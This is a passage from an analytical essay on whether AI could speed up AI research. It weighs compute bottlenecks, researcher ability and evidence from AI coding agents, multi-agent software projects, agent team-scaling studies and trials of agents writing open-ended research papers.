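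Another objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and computing power. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same field may add very little. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available for machine learning research rose more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and research did not depend on keeping it within a narrow range. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. Human speed would be an enormous improvement for them. Without evidence that they were near some limit, they would be wrong to assume that faster thinking could not help.

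One commenter pointed out that a company that had always worked at SlowCorp's speed would probably have adapted by choosing methods that need less human attention and more computing power. It might therefore do better than NormalCorp would if NormalCorp suddenly lost most of its time. The fair comparison with AutomatedCorp is a SlowCorp that has had time to adapt, which makes the expected speed-up smaller.

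Even if progress starts out 20 times as fast, it may not stay that fast for a year. Greenblatt and Lifland think diminishing returns are unlikely to keep the first year's overall AI progress below three years' worth, if the company proceeds at full speed and nothing outside it slows it down. Better algorithms are only part of AI progress, since companies also improve their models by using more chips.

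### Experiments that take as long as before

For a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, waiting for a one-week experiment is like waiting almost a year. Suppose a round of AI research takes five weeks of thinking and five weeks of training a model. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, the round still takes 5.1 weeks, so research is only about twice as fast. More copies may plan a better experiment, but they don't shorten the training either.

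A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff left out this delay. He imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show why the length of each round matters. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no lower limit. If every round takes at least a day, chip speed cannot become infinite in a finite time, even if each round brings an enormous improvement.

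An AI can already rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train large models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The paper predicts that the quick improvements will run out soon if the slower ones don't keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and simulation more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

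Researchers might use the time they save to choose their experiments more carefully. To estimate how far extra thinking can replace computing power, Whitfill and Wu looked at what four AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that it took a larger share of their spending. This suggests that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

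The answer reverses if progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best current model. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the best models grew quickly. The companies still spent a larger share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without these experiments. In that case, Whitfill and Wu find that even unlimited AI labour cannot cause an intelligence explosion unless each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider implausible. Neither changing the value of λ nor running the copies faster would alter this result.

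Their evidence is thin. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. A different proportion would not affect the result if it stayed constant, but the result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The gap between this estimate and the assumption shows how little outsiders know about the companies' use of computing power.

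Forethought suggests that as AI improves, better algorithms could let experiments and training use less computing power and finish sooner. It estimates that the efficiency of training and running language models doubles roughly every six months, so the same chips could run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also raise the standard for what counts as a large experiment. If the best model improves as quickly as experiments become more efficient, a company can't run any more experiments near that model's level than before. A commenter made the same objection to Greenblatt and Lifland's history of computing power, arguing that the total grew enormously but the number of experiments close to the best model did not.

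AI may also speed up some kinds of improvement more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes and uses the sum of their compute. If both use the same amount at first and AI reduces one to almost none, the whole system needs about half as much compute, and further improvements to that process hardly help. The result would be a short spurt of progress after human-level AI instead of a lasting acceleration.

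### Better researchers

Computing power can also be used to train a more capable AI. Under a single measure of research labour, this is equivalent to having more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to this equivalence because it implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the students can't do one necessary part of the research, adding more of them or making them think faster doesn't help.

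A reader of Davidson's later work raised a similar objection, imagining a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet. This person might easily find ideas that would be almost impossible for anyone else to find, so data on the diminishing returns of ordinary researchers would be of little use in predicting this person's progress. Davidson agreed that most of the acceleration would probably come from more capable AI, not from more copies or faster thinking.

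Davidson nevertheless defended converting ability into a number of researchers. Suppose one standard deviation of extra ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same gain as tripling the number of researchers. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, a genius who makes progress ten times as fast counts as about 510 average researchers. Davidson accepted that perhaps no number of average researchers could match the genius in reality. His forecast would still be right as long as each increase in ability kept speeding up progress by the same factor.

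He could not confirm how large that factor is. His median settings implied that research would become four times as fast if the best model had ten times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Another method, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies, gave a factor of only 2.2, which suggested he might have given too much weight to ability. But together with his other assumptions, the lower figure implied that running twice as many copies was better than doubling the effective training compute, which he thought was wrong.

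Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI improves, so they don't have to convert ability, number and speed into one another. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. In their model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents came into use, and they think it has been rising.

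## What happens when AI agents multiply or speed up the work

Programmers were among the first people to use AI heavily at work, and they keep detailed records of what they do. Some records come from companies where each programmer got more work done, and others come from projects where dozens of AI agents worked on one program at the same time.

### A company that doubled its output per programmer

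In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are added. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

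AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use stayed the same to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools and kept growing with use. But developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and chance can't clearly be ruled out for either. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

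The developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the tools helped most, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, which implies that its number of developers also grew by about half. The increase in pull requests came from both the extra workers Yudkowsky had in mind and the extra work per person Grace had in mind.

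Each developer got more done, but individual changes were not finished sooner. After the target was set, pull requests written with AI took about 22% longer from the first saved change to the final decision than others of the same size by the same developer. A developer who completes 2.09 times as many pull requests, each taking 22% longer, must have about 2.5 times as many under way at once. A project that needs ten pull requests, each building on the last, could take 22% longer than before, unless larger pull requests reduce the number it needs.

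A person who supervises several AI agents may get more done mainly by working on several things at once, which complicates Grace's claim that more work per person makes research less parallel.

Code review caused part of the delay. The number of people who reviewed code grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would not include faults that nobody had noticed yet.

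### From code to finished programs

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened to the extra code after programmers wrote it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

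| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it with other people's changes and decide when a version is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into a product.

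Suppose that AI's output and human effort start with equal weight at one stage, and AI then supplies x times as much while people do no more than before. An elasticity of 0.25 multiplies the output of that stage by

(½x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would not raise it by more than that. The equal weights on code and human effort are invented, but any weight on human effort limits how much extra code can raise output.

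These results fit Grace's second exception, in which growth speeds up some parts of the work but not others. If commits measure the speed of coding and every other activity takes as long as before, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding took about 36% of the original working time. Instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, had risen since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

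The evidence has gaps. Programmers who take up a new tool may be about to start a busy period anyway, although Demirer and colleagues found no such pattern in the weeks beforehand. Most of their data come from public projects and leave out much of the software that companies write for their own use. Releases can also contain very different numbers of improvements, but each counts as one release.

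### Sixty-four agents on one program

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he split the work among four separate copies of the code and put 16 agents on each. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, with two critical reviews of each change. At first none of the new code would compile into a working program. Fixing about 1,600 errors took roughly 12 more hours.

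The whole project took longer. Jarred Sumner, quoted on Willison's programming blog (2026), says he monitored the agents for most of 11 days, reading their output for mistakes and having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, change the procedure when something went wrong. Anthropic reports that the port produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks, and that projects of this kind used to take companies years.

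At the same pace, a single agent would have needed about 128 days to translate the code. If the other nine days had stayed the same, the project would have taken 137 days instead of 11. On these assumptions, 64 agents made the project about 12 times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.6. Adding more agents to the translation could have saved at most the two days it took. The estimate of λ is rough, because agents also did much of the work in the other nine days and nobody ran the project with one agent for comparison.

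The translation was easy to split among agents partly because people had already done much of the serial work. Bun's developers had spent years deciding how it should behave, and the agents could read those decisions in the old code. The agents also had a test suite with a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. An agent could therefore translate one file without waiting for another agent to work out what the next file should do.

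Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had tried something harder in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler from scratch without active human supervision. A compiler is a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 worth of computing. Their compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile version 6.9 of Linux, a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

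Compiling Linux is harder to divide among agents than passing thousands of small tests. If one fault stops the whole system from compiling, all 16 agents may run into it and try to fix it. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, a press report on the project, mentions that Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as an "oracle" to make parallel work possible. If GCC compiles most of the files and the new compiler compiles only a few, any failure must come from those few, so each agent can look for faults in a different part of the system.

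GCC here is an example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology. It let more agents do useful work without making any of them faster. But it could do this only because somebody had already built a working compiler. Carlini also stressed that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

Anthropic sells the model that both projects used. The projects show that many agents can complete a large program together, but neither compared teams of different sizes, so they don't show how much the 16th or 64th agent adds.

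### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

To study when extra agents help, Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately; in the second, they talked to each other; in the third, a coordinator directed them; and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion.

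| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office work with software tools | 62.9% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| System administration and similar computer tasks | 34.4% | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 2% to 15% lower |
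| Planning how to make objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% to 70% lower |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate was 34.9% for a single agent and 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. One agent looked into news and regulation, another read a company's official filings, and a third assessed how the company's operations would be affected. The three could work at the same time, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

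The Minecraft tasks were mostly sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check which materials were available, and a third make the wall. Only the third job was needed, because looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could already see the materials. The team used part of its budget on messages that didn't help.

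Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily the tasks divide. Complexity alone does not explain it, since the financial and Minecraft tasks score almost the same on their measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42). But they had only six sets of tasks, and other differences between Minecraft and finance may matter too. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

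The experiment probably makes large teams look worse than they would in practice. Four agents with a shared budget each get about a quarter of the steps one agent would have, so the experiment tests whether to divide a fixed amount of work among more agents, not whether a company gains from paying for additional agents. Kim and colleagues also measured how often each team succeeded rather than how long it took. A team might succeed less often but finish much sooner when it succeeds.

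Their largest teams had only four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger groups that built web applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, a sign that coordination was taking up more of their effort. This measures how much computation the agents used, so it does not show whether twelve agents finished sooner or built something better than eight.

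Trammell proposed an experiment in which growing teams of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, and none of these comparisons does this. The results support his idea that the useful size of a team depends on the task and its tools, but they don't give a value of λ for research.

### What software can show about research

Research also involves writing code, checking results and combining several people's work, so software projects are useful evidence about those activities. They can show how long people wait for reviews, or what happens when two agents try to change the same file. If writing the code for an experiment takes a tenth of the effort with AI, but researchers still have to decide whether to believe the result, their field may face the same bottleneck as the company whose reviewers could not keep up.

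Software is a worse guide to work that depends on a new idea. A translation of Bun is finished when it behaves like the original, but someone looking for a theory of stable goals has no original to compare it with and may not know which tests it should pass.

Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages. Lattner was generally impressed, and thought AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and judgement more important. If he is right, these software projects may make research look more parallel than it is, because the people who set them up had already made many of the decisions that researchers would have to make one after another.

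It could also make research look more serial than it has to be. Companies review code because a fault can harm their customers, but a researcher trying an idea may not need such careful checks. Some scientific questions also have quick, reliable tests. For example, the number of agents that can usefully search for a better compression algorithm may be much closer to the 64 that translated Bun than to the one that did best in Minecraft.

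### Two unanswered research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without an automatic score. For each of two unpublished AI papers, an agent was given the main question and wrote its own paper about it. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of prediction model. Because the original papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

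Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credit for computing for its experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

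The agents abandoned good ideas too early. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, dropped them all and concluded that no solution of that kind existed. It never fundamentally changed direction, although it had more than 100 hours left. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts.

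Running these agents faster would probably not have helped much. Each spent less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline. A faster researcher can complete a chain of insights sooner, but only if they can find the next step, and agents that stop looking after the first few failures gain little from more time. More thinking within each step did seem to help, since in trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agents read less of the literature and wrote much worse papers.

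More copies might have helped more than faster ones. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of producing an acceptable paper, 20 agents have a 64% chance of producing at least one. At $3,000 each, they would cost up to $60,000, excluding chips. But the chances may not be independent, because copies of the same model may all give up on the same good idea. Somebody also has to recognise an acceptable paper among the 20.

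AI reviewers might be able to do that. The agents asked AI systems to review their drafts, which found many of the same faults as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. A reliable AI reviewer would make parallel attempts much more valuable, because a company could run many and keep the best.

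Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely the agents were to produce a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. The median answer was 30%. If that was right, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team's leading members had already argued that runaway self-improvement was unlikely soon, and they disclosed this as a possible source of bias. The team repeated one test with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for advanced AI research.

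The failures are still informative because they did not come from a lack of technical skill. The agents that fixed known faults in small language models kept improving because they had a score to raise. In these two projects, agents had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant the idea was wrong or they had tested it badly.

### A forecast of team size

If people keep making these decisions while AI does the rest, research teams may grow at first and shrink later, as Fourie forecasts. In his model, the leader of a laboratory has a fixed amount of attention, and the team carries out the work. The laboratory's output is proportional to X^β, where X is the amount of this work and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.6, twice as much work produces about 1.5 times as much output, because the leader has to divide the same attention among more projects. β has the same effect as λ,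 but the loss comes from the limits of one person's judgement.

Suppose that a leader starts with four team members, β is 0.6, and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI can eventually take over every task except the leader's, Fourie's equations give these team sizes:

| Share of the team's tasks that AI does | Members besides the leader |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 25 |
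| 99% | 10 |
| 100% | 0 |

The team grows so large because at 90% automation the laboratory does more than 60 times as much work as at the start. The model holds wages and the price of AI fixed, and does not account for whether society would pay for so much research. With these numbers, the team is largest when AI does about 93% of the tasks. Across the range of values Fourie considers plausible, the median for this peak is 91%.

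His median date for this peak is early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it can do the work, or mid-2028 if adoption takes longer. In both cases, he assumes that laboratories eventually let AI do every task it can. If adoption instead levels off between 80% and 100%, teams start to shrink in only half of his simulations.

The data so far show neither effect. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through more than 36,000 early versions of papers up to December 2025. In both mostly computational and mostly physical work, AI had not detectably changed the number of authors per paper. He considers this a baseline because, according to a survey of social scientists, the use of coding agents rose sharply at the end of 2025.

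The dates are the most speculative part of the forecast. Fourie bases them on measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that AI will progress similarly on research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that could already do the programming for a research paper but could not write one that the experts would accept. If that gap closes slowly, teams could keep growing for longer than Fourie predicts. He plans to test the forecast on papers written up to the end of 2029, starting with algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, which involve almost no physical work.
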